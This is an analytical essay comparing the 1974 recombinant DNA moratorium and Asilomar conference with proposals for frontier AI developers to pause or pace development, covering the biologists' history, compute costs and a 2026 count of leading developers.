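# Does concentrated AI compute recreate the small community behind the Asilomar moratorium?

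## What is being compared?

The 1974 moratorium was a voluntary halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, and usually then copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 a small group of American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop the experiments. The halt lasted until February 1975, when scientists from many countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, to decide how the work could continue safely.

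People who worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence have often cited the Asilomar moratorium as evidence that researchers can restrain themselves. The comparison returned to the news in autumn 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies said that development should slow down. On American public radio, Fountain's *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (2026) asked whether AI's leaders could follow the biologists, and KASU's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) took up the same question a day later. One version of the comparison depends on both groups being small. Molecular biology was a small field in 1974, and today only a few organisations can pay for the computing power that the most capable AI models require, so perhaps those few could hold back as the biologists did.

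### From Berg's experiment to the guidelines

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours, to other DNA. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory objected that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and Berg paused further work with the molecules. At the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in 1973, Herbert Boyer described a method that made it far easier to join DNA from any two organisms, and the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee published its call for a moratorium in *Science* on 26 July 1974. About 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists met at Asilomar in February 1975, and the meeting recommended that research resume under strict safety rules. According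 to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, issued guidelines in July 1976 and could enforce them by withholding money.

Nobody enforced the moratorium itself, yet everyone kept to it, Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The episode is evidence that ambitious scientists, competing for discoveries, stopped promising work for about seven months because their peers asked them to. It is not evidence that a halt averts disaster, since MIRI's summary of the findings described the dangers that had motivated the conference as "effectively nonexistent" in hindsight.

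### What it takes to train a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a frontier developer is an organisation able to train one. Such a model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training begins with more or less random numbers. The developer's computers run a passage of text through the network, compare its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems correctly.

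All of this is arithmetic, and the amount of it is the training compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defines compute as the processing power needed to train or run a model and gives the usual unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single addition or multiplication. For the first stage of training there is a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of words or word-pieces in the training text)

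The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a model with one trillion parameters, all active at every step, on 15 trillion word-pieces therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations. A single AI chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 7,000 years, and 30,000 chips together would need about three months. These are round numbers for illustration, not figures from any company, but they show why training a frontier model requires buying or renting a very large data centre.

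A developer could train a smaller model, but capability rises with scale. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes a continuing trend in which AI systems become reliably more capable as developers add data and chips. Anyone who wants to match the best models therefore has to spend close to what the best-funded developers spend, unless they find a cheaper method.

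Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, and it rises as methods improve. This makes it harder to govern AI by governing compute. The policy proposal *Taking control* (2023) would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, about a ninetieth of the run in the example above. Because researchers regularly find techniques that get more out of the same compute, the proposal also gives an international body the job of revising the threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the more general point that capability grows through both computing power and better algorithms, so if governments limit only one, it can keep growing through the other.

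Cheap copying also complicates the comparison. Training a model is expensive, but the result is a file of parameters that costs little to copy. The developer of a closed model keeps this file on its own machines, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify it. There may be few organisations able to train a frontier model but very many people who hold a fairly recent one. A promise among those organisations not to train new models would not affect the files those people already have.

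### The argument that joins them

Put as steps, the inference from 1974 to the present runs like this:

1. The 1974 moratorium held because the people able to do the experiments were few and knew one another.
2. The cost of training compute makes frontier developers few.
3. So the frontier developers could agree to hold back, and keep to the agreement.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. The historical premise relies on two conditions, that the biologists were few and that they knew one another, but the premise about compute establishes only that the frontier developers are few. The argument also needs the developers to be connected in whatever way restrained the biologists, to stay few for as long as the restraint must last, and to all be within reach of the same agreement. It also compares individual scientists who ran their own laboratories in 1974 with organisations in 2026 that have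 investors and large staffs and in which governments take an interest.

The British astronomer Martin Rees supports the historical premise. Grace quotes him as writing in 2003 that a voluntary consensus "would be far harder to achieve today", because the scientific community had become far larger and competition more intense. Expensive compute may shrink the field again, which would make restraint easier if growth is what made it harder. But Rees also cited competition, and the remaining competitors may compete just as intensely.

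Few sources state the whole inference explicitly. The clearest statement is in *Pause Advocacy*, an unsigned wiki page from the EA Crux Project. It says that only "a handful of frontier labs" are involved, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and that this makes coordination "theoretically feasible". The next sentence offers Asilomar as a precedent. The page does not argue that the biologists succeeded because there were few of them, or that AI companies resemble them in anything but number.

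Other writing on the hopeful side supports parts of the argument. A commentary in Fortune (2024) argued that frameworks led by scientists had worked for DNA, nuclear technology and the internet, and proposed a conference of no more than two dozen AI scientists from all the key countries. Somebody would have to select this group, and the commentary called for its members to be shielded from special interests and geopolitical pressure, which is nearly the opposite of trusting the companies that happen to own the chips. *Coordinated Pausing* addresses the argument's conclusion, examining how frontier developers could pause together if one of them discovered dangerous capabilities in a model. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that labs should pause on such a discovery. That is good evidence of a shared opinion about what labs ought to do, but little evidence of whether a lab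 would pause while its rivals carried on.

People assume the argument more often than they defend it. Its critics have been more explicit, perhaps because criticizing an analogy is easier than constructing one.

### Where the objections strike

The most basic doubt is whether the moratorium held because the field was small. Grace lists eleven factors that participants and observers credited for the success of Asilomar, including the cooperation of funding bodies, the fear of legislation and the presence of journalists. Field size is also on the list, but it rests on Rees's remark alone. Because the list covers the conference and the guidelines as well as the halt, some of the factors cannot explain why laboratories stopped in 1974. For example, the lawyers' warnings about liability came later, on the last night of the conference. Still, if another factor was the main reason the moratorium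 held, we can learn little about whether AI developers can stop by counting them.

Other critics deny that AI is a small field. Josh Thorsteinson, in a comment on an online forum, wrote that the molecular biology community was small and mostly American, while the AI research community is "massive and globally dispersed". Michael Rogers (2023), who had covered the 1975 conference as a reporter, made a similar point about companies, saying that hundreds of them work on AI and none is as easy to regulate as a university. Both descriptions are fair, but they describe AI as a whole. The argument is about the frontier, and it could still be true that only a few organisations can train the most capable models.

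The other developers matter only if they can catch up, and there is reason to think they can. The Lawfare article, discussing a new and unusually capable model from Anthropic, argued that the company had no secret technique and that other developers would match the model in time, "first just a few, then considerably more". It gave the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had roughly matched an OpenAI model within a few months of its announcement. The objection is that the present count, even if correct, will not last. Its force depends on how long the halt lasts compared with the lead, meaning the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do now. A halt shorter than the lead need bind only the leaders. The biologists' halt was brief, and they expected to resume their research after the conference. Thorsteinson thinks an AI pause would have to last much longer, probably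 without a fixed end, in which case followers who never agreed to anything would reach the frontier while the leaders stood still.

Even if the number of firms stays small, they might not form a community. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* drew hopeful lessons from 1975 but noted that most recombinant DNA researchers then worked in public institutions, where they could meet and speak freely, while a handful of secretive companies drive AI. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* drew the same contrast. Berg raised a similar worry about science in general in 2008, in a passage that Grace quotes. He warned that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for the approach he had helped to invent.

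Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the worry as a prisoner's dilemma. Two labs would both rather slow down together than race. But each gains by racing if the other slows, and loses by slowing if the other races, so both race. The textbook version of this game has only two players, so having few players cannot by itself solve the problem. Something else has to change the payoffs, such as penalties or an expectation of dealing with the same rival repeatedly. The biologists may have had something of this kind, but the premise that compute is concentrated does not establish that AI labs have it too.

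Some of the organisations that can train frontier models, or soon could, are in states that regard each other as rivals. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought this decisive. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would simply continue, and that no one had a means of enforcement that could persuade them to stop. By September he was proposing to pace AI development, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that his plan relied on coordination among the leading labs, with help from democratic governments, and on agreements with authoritarian governments that he expected to be difficult. This differs from the 1974 moratorium, in which scientists wrote a letter and other scientists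 complied. Compliance in 1974 may also have been less complete than it looks. Thorsteinson says the moratorium did not stop the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme from pursuing the same techniques. If he is right, the universal compliance that Grace describes was compliance among scientists who worked in the open.

Other critics would object even if the argument succeeded, because they dislike the idea of a few people deciding. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that AI's own Asilomar meeting, an invitation-only conference that produced a set of principles in 2017, took over problematic features of the original along with its name. Allyn, in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), reports the fear that a slowdown among the largest companies would entrench them just as others were catching up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether an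 industry should police itself at all, and remarks that the executive proposing to pace the race runs the company that is winning it. These objections concern the legitimacy of restraint by a small group, but they also bear on its feasibility, since smaller firms, governments and the public may refuse to go along with an arrangement they regard as a cartel.

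## How small was the recombinant DNA field, and did its size make the moratorium hold?

The comparison between the 1974 moratorium and AI depends on the claim that the moratorium held because few people could do the experiments and they knew one another. By July 1974 few people had done such experiments, and most of them knew one another. But many more could have started, and the moratorium had other advantages besides the field's small size.

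### Counting the field

The lowest count includes only the laboratories that had already copied foreign DNA in bacteria. When Berg's committee called for the halt, it listed the past year's achievements: bacteria with added genes for antibiotic resistance, frog genes copied in *E. coli*, and unpublished work on fruit-fly DNA. This work, referenced in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), came from the laboratories of Stanley Cohen, David Hogness and Ronald Davis at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), with a few collaborators. By this count, the field was a handful of laboratories, most within an hour's drive of one another.

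A wider count includes the specialists who understood the tools. In September 1972 about 50 molecular biologists from 12 countries, nearly 20 of them American, met in Basel to discuss the enzymes that bacteria use to cut DNA. They spent one evening on how researchers might use these enzymes to build hybrid molecules and whether that would be dangerous.

Writers usually cite a figure of about 150, which counts the people at the Asilomar conference rather than everyone in the field. Berg drew up the final list himself, inviting about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries. Eight of the Americans worked at Stanford. The list included lawyers, government officials and many virologists and plant scientists who had never joined two pieces of DNA. It left out others who could have done so, since nobody tried to invite every qualified laboratory.

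The field is largest if we count every laboratory that could have used the method. Cohen (2013), in *DNA cloning*, writes that virtually any laboratory with modest skills in genetics and biochemistry could follow the procedure that he and Boyer published in November 1973. Berg went further, telling Grace in an interview that it "could literally be a high school science experiment". Nobody seems to have counted these laboratories at the time, but there must have been hundreds. The NIH had funded a rapid expansion of American biology since the 1940s, and Britain, France, Switzerland and West Germany also had strong centres.

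The highest count matters most for a moratorium, because a halt has to restrain people who might start the work as well as those already doing it. The scientists of 1974 seem to have understood this. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, observed that leading researchers grew worried when the technique spread to people without exceptional skill, ending what had been "a virtual monopoly". On this reading, scientists called for the moratorium partly because the field was ceasing to be small. They still knew most of the people using the method, but could see that this would soon change.

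The group that called for the moratorium was smaller and more tightly knit than the group that had to obey it. The eleven scientists who signed the call formed 55 possible pairs, and plausibly nearly all of those pairs had met. The 150 people at Asilomar formed 11,175, most of which had probably never spoken. Fredrickson describes the conference as a gathering of three or four separate subcultures, including the virologists and the specialists in viruses that infect bacteria. Each had its own jargon, and each suspected that the others would restrict its research and spare their own.

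### A telephone call, a vote and a letter

The network's first success came three years before the moratorium. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, one of Berg's graduate students, attended a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor and described Berg's planned SV40 experiment. Her instructor, Pollack, telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. Pollack was 31 and had no authority over a Stanford professor. Berg later recalled being annoyed and arguing back, but he then asked other colleagues, who were generally negative, and talked it over with David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for most of a night. That autumn he postponed the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*, telephoned Pollack with the news, and asked him to help organise a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses.

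This probably would not have happened between strangers. The objection passed from a student to her teacher to her supervisor within days, and Berg could check it with people whose judgement he trusted. Pollack gave a less flattering reason for his part in it. In an interview that Grace quotes, he said that he was free to worry because his own career did not depend on the technique, and that if he had been using it he would probably have found a rationalisation.

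A larger group moved just as quickly at the Gordon Conference in June 1973. Boyer described the new method on the fourth day. Late that afternoon two researchers from Cambridge, England, Ed Ziff and Paul Sedat, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss hazards. The next morning the remaining participants talked for about half an hour. They voted overwhelmingly to write to the National Academy of Sciences and, by a smaller majority, to publish the letter.

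The Academy asked Singer who should lead a study, and she suggested Berg. He chose six colleagues, and the group met at MIT on 17 April 1974 and settled the main recommendations that day. Most of the seven studied viruses or cancer, and none was an expert on plasmids, the small rings of DNA that Cohen and Boyer were using to carry genes into bacteria.

How four more scientists came to sign the letter is perhaps the best evidence that the field's small size helped. According to the journalist John Lear, whose account Fredrickson repeats, Cohen had asked to join the committee and Berg had turned him down. When Cohen learned that no plasmid expert had been present, he feared that the recommendations would single out his field, and threatened to write a rival letter with Boyer. Berg then invited Cohen, and later Boyer, Hogness and Davis, to endorse the committee's report. Cohen describes a smoother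 process, in which the committee widened its focus to antibiotic resistance and invited the four to help with the final wording. In both accounts, the four ran the laboratories whose achievements the letter listed. Berg could bring in everyone known to be ahead by contacting four people, all in or near his university. If there had been forty such laboratories in ten countries, one disgruntled leader could easily have refused to join and carried on with the work.

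A small community can also put pressure on its more cautious members. In August 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the NIH, gave a talk at Cold Spring Harbor about hybrid viruses that he thought might be hazardous. He was reluctant to share samples unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and the director of the laboratory, confronted him during the coffee break and threatened to complain to the director of the NIH, to the journal *Science* and to Congress unless Lewis shared the viruses. Lewis supplied them the next month. He did persuade the NIH to make future recipients sign a memorandum on safety, but Fredrickson notes that a number of researchers failed to live up to it. These researchers belonged to the same small community and broke a written promise only a few years before the moratorium, so knowing one another evidently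 did not guarantee compliance.

### The enzyme and the plasmid

Researchers in 1973 also depended on one another for materials. To copy a foreign gene, they needed something to cut DNA and something to carry the piece into a bacterium in a form the bacterium would copy.

The cutting tool was EcoRI, an enzyme that Boyer's laboratory had isolated from *E. coli*. It cuts DNA wherever the six-letter sequence GAATTC occurs. DNA has four letters, so any given six-letter sequence turns up by chance about once in 4^6 = 4,096 positions, and the resulting pieces are long enough to hold a few genes. EcoRI also cuts the two strands at slightly different points, leaving short loose ends that stick to any other piece cut with the same enzyme.

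The carrier was pSC101, a plasmid from Cohen's laboratory. EcoRI cuts pSC101 in only one place, so a researcher could open the ring, let a piece of foreign DNA stick to the open ends, and seal the joins with a second enzyme. The researcher then mixed the enlarged rings with *E. coli* that had been treated to take up DNA. Most of the bacteria did not take up a ring, but pSC101 carries a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline, so adding tetracycline killed the bacteria without the plasmid. The survivors multiplied and copied the foreign gene along with the plasmid.

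Anyone who controlled EcoRI or pSC101 could in principle have controlled the experiments, but Boyer did not try to. In the interview *Wonderful Life*, he recalls that his laboratory gave Berg "enough enzyme to last a lifetime" when Berg asked for some EcoRI. He also gave samples to others, and several of the discoveries that made the method possible came from people testing the enzyme he had given them.

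Cohen did set conditions for sharing the plasmid pSC101. They appear in a memo of 27 August 1974, *Self-Regulation re: Molecular Cloning Experiments*, which is evidently his, since its writer describes pSC101 as his own laboratory's finding. Before he sent them the plasmid, recipients had to state that they would not use it to put DNA from tumour viruses or disease-causing human viruses into bacteria. They also agreed not to create combinations of antibiotic resistance unknown in nature, and not to pass the plasmid on to other laboratories. The conditions on viral DNA and antibiotic resistance are close to the two classes of experiment that Berg's committee asked everyone to defer. Cohen wrote that pSC101 was the only carrier known to work for almost a year, so the scientists who held it could regulate the whole technique before any official restriction. As far as he knew, nobody had broken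 the agreement.

The memo is useful because Cohen wrote it during the moratorium rather than decades later, but he was arguing in it that scientists could be trusted to regulate themselves. He admitted that he could not enforce the terms once a plasmid had left his laboratory. He also mentioned "very few instances" of scientists who might have been prepared to do experiments that he considered hazardous. At least some of the leaders therefore knew which scientists were tempted.

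This control over materials helps explain why no one rushed into the riskiest experiments between the autumn of 1973 and July 1974. It explains less about the moratorium, because other groups were developing alternatives while it was in force. In September 1974 a group that included Boyer described a second plasmid that could carry foreign DNA. Noreen and Kenneth Murray in Edinburgh published altered versions of a bacterial virus for the same purpose, and Davis's group at Stanford followed in November. By the time of the conference, a researcher who disliked Cohen's terms could have asked another group for materials.

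Berg's earlier restraint did not stop others from developing gene cloning. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* argues that when Berg's laboratory suspended its tumour-virus experiments, it inadvertently left an opening for Cohen and Boyer to develop the technique with other materials. This may overstate the pause's role, since Cohen traces his experiments to his long-standing interest in antibiotic resistance, which he would have pursued in any case. But the pause did not slow him, even though he worked just down the hallway from Berg.

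### Other reasons the halt might have held

NIH funding is the most obvious rival explanation, but scientists observed the moratorium before the NIH had any rules to enforce. Baltimore told Grace that the NIH provided more than 90% of research funds at the time, and he credited this leverage with making biologists follow the later guidelines. If he is right about the share, the agency could have ended almost any American career in the field.

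In France, a government research agency did enforce the halt. Fredrickson reports in a footnote that the agency imposed a moratorium similar to the American one when it reviewed research grants in the summer of 1974. In the United States, the director of the NIH announced on 18 July 1974, the day Berg presented the letter to the press, that he would act promptly on its recommendations. An American biologist considering defying the letter that summer could guess that its writers would soon be advising the agency that paid for his laboratory. The American halt was voluntary, but biologists may have had the NIH in mind when they observed it.

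The signatories' standing probably mattered at least as much. Krimsky wrote that the list "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology". Watson already had a Nobel Prize, and Baltimore, Daniel Nathans and Berg would each win one within six years. These people refereed papers, recommended candidates for jobs and sat on committees. Cohen's memo refers to "very substantial peer group pressures" after the letter appeared, which is evidence from the time that scientists felt them. The Academy added its own authority. Its president insisted that the document not look like a private letter among colleagues, and reviewers changed its tone from self-sacrifice by the signers to a call on scientists everywhere.

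The effect of prestige is hard to separate from the effect of the field's small size. Famous scientists have influence in large fields too, but people fear disappointing a particular scientist only if that scientist knows who they are. I expect prestige and small size reinforced each other near the centre of the network, in California and at Cold Spring Harbor. Farther out, say in Kyoto or Warsaw, reputation and the Academy's endorsement must have mattered more.

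The moratorium also restricted rather little. Berg's committee asked scientists to defer two classes of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses that could copy it. For a third class, putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, it asked only that they weigh their plans carefully. Baltimore later explained that the choice was strategic, because the committee expected people to accept the first two restrictions without much thought, whereas the case against the third was vaguer and would have made the whole statement harder to win support for. Much recombinant DNA research therefore continued. In late 1974, while the moratorium was in force, Hogness, a signatory, reported cloning fruit-fly genes.

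Some scientists did give up real work. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist at the University of Alabama, sent a 16-page memorandum to the signatories in August 1974 and hundreds of copies to other biologists. He pledged to stop his experiments of the first class and not to begin any of the second. But everyone knew that a conference would take place early in 1975, so they could expect the sacrifice to end. Grace concludes that a halt of this size is weak evidence about whether the same scientists could have stopped the field indefinitely if the dangers had looked worse.

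Fear of outside control may also have helped the moratorium hold. The lawyers' warnings about liability came too late to explain the halt, but concern about regulation began earlier. In his August memo, Cohen worried that alarming press coverage would lead outsiders to impose stringent restrictions, and he urged his correspondent to stress how responsible scientists had already been. Anyone who shared this worry had a reason to obey the moratorium even if he considered the hazards imaginary, because one publicised violation might have led Congress to intervene. Scientists in a large field would have had the same incentive, but each could more easily have left it to others to comply.

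The way scientists earn credit may have made breaking the moratorium pointless. Fredrickson stresses that a researcher gets recognition for a discovery only by publishing a full account that others can check. A biologist who secretly did a forbidden experiment in 1974 would have gained nothing until he published it, and publication would have exposed him. This deterrent needed no inspectors and would have worked as well with a thousand laboratories as with ten. It did not deter people who did not want to publish, such as the Soviet weapons scientists.

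Grace reports that everyone observed the moratorium, but her notes lead back to statements by Berg and Singer, two of the conference's organisers. Nobody inspected or surveyed laboratories. The claim is plausible, because rivals would have quickly pointed out any published result that broke the moratorium, but the evidence shows only that no violation became known.

Little direct evidence supports the idea that the field's small size helped the moratorium hold. Grace's section "Size of Field" relies only on Rees's remark, and her summary presents his suspicion as fact, stating that the small size "made it easier to organize anything". The participants Grace interviewed or quotes gave other reasons for Asilomar's success. Berg praised the presence of journalists and the decision to discuss science as well as risk, and both he and Baltimore thought it essential that the meeting had kept to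 scientific questions. People inside a small field may take its size for granted, so their failure to mention it is only weak evidence that it didn't matter. Still, the case for size has to rest on the events, above all how quickly Berg assembled the signatories, rather than on participants' testimony.

### Complaints about the consensus

Some participants in the conference that ended the moratorium felt that the organisers had forced an agreement on them, and some outsiders objected that the participants should not have been deciding alone.

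Cohen and Boyer, whose method had started the controversy, were among the unhappiest. Boyer called the week a nightmare of accusations and shouting. Cohen said that people with contrary views had been afraid to express them, and that "a steam roller had taken over". Henry Bourne, a historian of the UCSF laboratories, concludes from such recollections that the apparent consensus was partly due to fear.

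The organisers closely controlled the outcome. They planned to present the final statement as their own, without a vote, because they expected to lose one. When the participants insisted on a vote, the organisers won easily, with only four or five hands raised against them. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg were among the dissenters. Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, voted in favour, but later explained that he had not had time to consider the issues and so could not be completely negative. Robert Sinsheimer of the California Institute of Technology thought the published report differed in several significant respects from the draft the meeting had approved. The organisers also refused to publish the plasmid panel's full report alongside their own statement, because they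 feared it would look like a minority view.

None of this proves coercion. Three eminent men publicly voted no and suffered no obvious harm. But a junior researcher, whose next grant application might go to one of the organisers for review, had more to lose. If some of the consensus came from deference or fear, the closeness of the community contributed to it, since an anonymous member of a large profession has less reason to care who sees him vote. That closeness made agreement quick, but it also makes it harder to tell how sincere the agreement was.

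In an open letter that participants received on the third day, the activist group Science for the People argued that molecular biologists were not capable of "wisely regulating this development alone" and asked them to continue the moratorium until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. All nine signatories were at Harvard, MIT or Boston University, and they included working molecular biologists and bacterial geneticists, so the dispute was within the profession as well as outside it. Krimsky faulted the organisers for drawing on too few disciplines, with little representation from the health sciences and none from environmental groups, but conceded that they might have lost control of the issues in a more open process. Anderson thought that only a handful of those present had ever handled dangerous microbes, and called the rest "a bunch of innocents abroad".

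Excluding these people made the February 1975 meeting easier but the following years harder. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT for three months, later extended to six, and set up a review board of mostly non-scientists. Activists sued the NIH, and members of Congress drafted bills to control the research. Fredrickson, who dealt with much of this as NIH director, describes half a decade of recriminations. The small circle could not make the agreement its members had reached binding on everyone else.

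### Obedience in a larger field

The purely voluntary period was short. The conference ended on 27 February 1975, and the next day an NIH advisory committee adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. When the NIH issued full guidelines in 1976, it at first had each institution sign an agreement to comply. Two private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, required the same of the scientists they supported.

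Meanwhile the method was spreading, although witnesses disagree about when the materials went on sale. Berg told Grace that all the reagents were available commercially about a year after his own first experiments, or around 1973. That seems too early, because Boyer was still supplying EcoRI as a gift and Cohen was rationing pSC101. New England Biolabs and other American suppliers began selling restriction enzymes in the mid-1970s. In the memoir *Fritz about Fritz*, a microbiologist who worked in Uppsala from 1979 to 1981 remembers having to extract the enzymes from bacteria himself because they were not yet on the market. Perhaps they were hard to get in Sweden, or one of these memories is wrong. The scientists who first controlled the materials lost that control within a few years. By 1997, when the patents on Cohen and Boyer's method expired, 461 licensees had paid to use it.

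Companies were the obvious test of compliance, because the guidelines did not bind anyone who took no money from the NIH. According to Baltimore, everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation of the NIH's advisory committee, though many critics had expected firms to ignore the guidelines. Berg recalled that companies conformed more faithfully than almost any academic centre. He attributed this to pressure from neighbours, which does not depend on friendship or small numbers. Companies had laboratories in the middle of towns, and if the neighbours had learned that a firm was evading the safety rules, they would have picketed it and perhaps closed it down. Secure facilities cost less than a picket or a closure, and companies could afford them more easily than universities could. In addition, for the first five or ten years most firms employed nobody who knew how to use the technique.

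These are the recollections, some forty years later, of two men with reason to be proud of the system they had helped to build. Berg also remembered that the drug company Eli Lilly sent someone to Asilomar, but the list of participants that Fredrickson prints includes people from Merck, General Electric, Roche and Searle, and nobody from Lilly. That slip doesn't discredit the main point, for which Grace found no counterexample. But no one was auditing the practice, so "everyone" and "every" are strong words to use about it.

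The best-known breach took place at UCSF, close to the centre of the original network, among well-connected researchers who knew the rules. In early 1977 they were racing other groups to clone the rat insulin gene, and they used pBR322, a plasmid developed in Boyer's laboratory, before the NIH had certified it for such work. They later destroyed the clones and repeated the experiment with an approved plasmid. *Science* revealed the episode that September, and a Senate subcommittee questioned the scientists about it. *Early Cloning and Recombinant DNA Technology at Herbert W. Boyer's UCSF Laboratory* (Betlach, 2002), an interview with a member of the laboratory, covers the certification of its plasmids and the conflicts over sharing them.

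The violation was minor compared with what people had feared in 1974, since the NIH certified the plasmid a few months later. Compliance was also becoming easier. The restrictions changed little until the end of 1978, after which the NIH relaxed them repeatedly as experiments continued without accidents. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace that the recommendations had become essentially the only way to operate, and that they were "not very hard" to follow. Commercial interest, which Rees and others expected to undermine restraint, mainly influenced politicians. Berg believed that Congress lost interest in a ban once Genentech, the company Boyer had co-founded, showed that there was money to be made.

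The field's small size therefore does more to explain how the moratorium began than why scientists kept complying. It let one objection reach Berg by telephone and helped him get the leading laboratories to sign a single letter within three months of the committee's meeting. Once the letter was out, it probably mattered as much that the request was modest and came from respected scientists as that few people received it. Later, the field was much larger and most of its scientists had never met Berg. Their compliance depended on grants, local opinion and rules that grew steadily lighter. If there are few frontier AI developers, that may help them call a halt quickly, as it helped the biologists, but the history gives little reason to think it would be enough to sustain one.

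## Who can train a frontier model, and who controls the computing power?

Berg could reach every leading recombinant DNA laboratory in 1974 by contacting four people. In AI, the number of people an organiser would have to contact depends on which developers matter. In mid-November 2026, three developers had the best models on an independent ranking. About seven were within six months of the best, and at least thirteen trained large general-purpose models. Some of these developers rent their chips from other companies, and nearly all the chips depend on a handful of manufacturers. Some researchers have proposed using that dependence to enforce limits that developers might not keep voluntarily.

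### Counting the developers

| What counts as a frontier developer | Who qualifies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Made one of the three best public models in mid-November 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 |
| Ranked among the top three labs at some point between August and November 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI; also Moonshot on an older version of the test | 5 or 6 |
| Signed the White House accord on AI safety in September 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | 5 |
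| Had a public model no more than about six months behind the best in early December 2026 | the same five, Moonshot, Amazon | 7 |
| Trains large general-purpose models at all | the same seven, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Microsoft, Mistral, Xiaomi, Z.AI | at least 13 |

The shortest list of frontier developers comes from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm whose index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three places on 18 November.

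Those three had not been on top for long. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) placed SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX) level with OpenAI and behind only Anthropic. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third and Google seventh. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that month that many industry insiders were questioning whether Google could still catch up. By 28 October, Google ranked first, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). A meeting of the top three labs in early September would therefore have excluded Google, which led the ranking eight weeks later.

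The measured gap between models depends on the choice of test as much as on the date. On 23 October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model from Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, had scored 55 on the index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Four days later, Artificial Analysis replaced several of the index's tests, so that 60% of the index came from tests with private questions or answers. On the new version, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, twelve points behind the leader (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Developers can tune a model to public tests, perhaps without meaning to, and this may explain part of the fall. The new version also added a test of scientific research tasks, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and the best model 63%.

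*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days, by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo was 177, which puts both within six months of the frontier. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, used a different index and found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January.

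Raschka's comparison omits the closed models of Meta and SpaceXAI, but both companies probably qualify. Ergo scored the same as Claude Fable 5, so a six-month limit in practice means roughly matching that model. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 scored within a point of it in August, and the company has since released Grok 4.7. Meta ranked above SpaceXAI in September.

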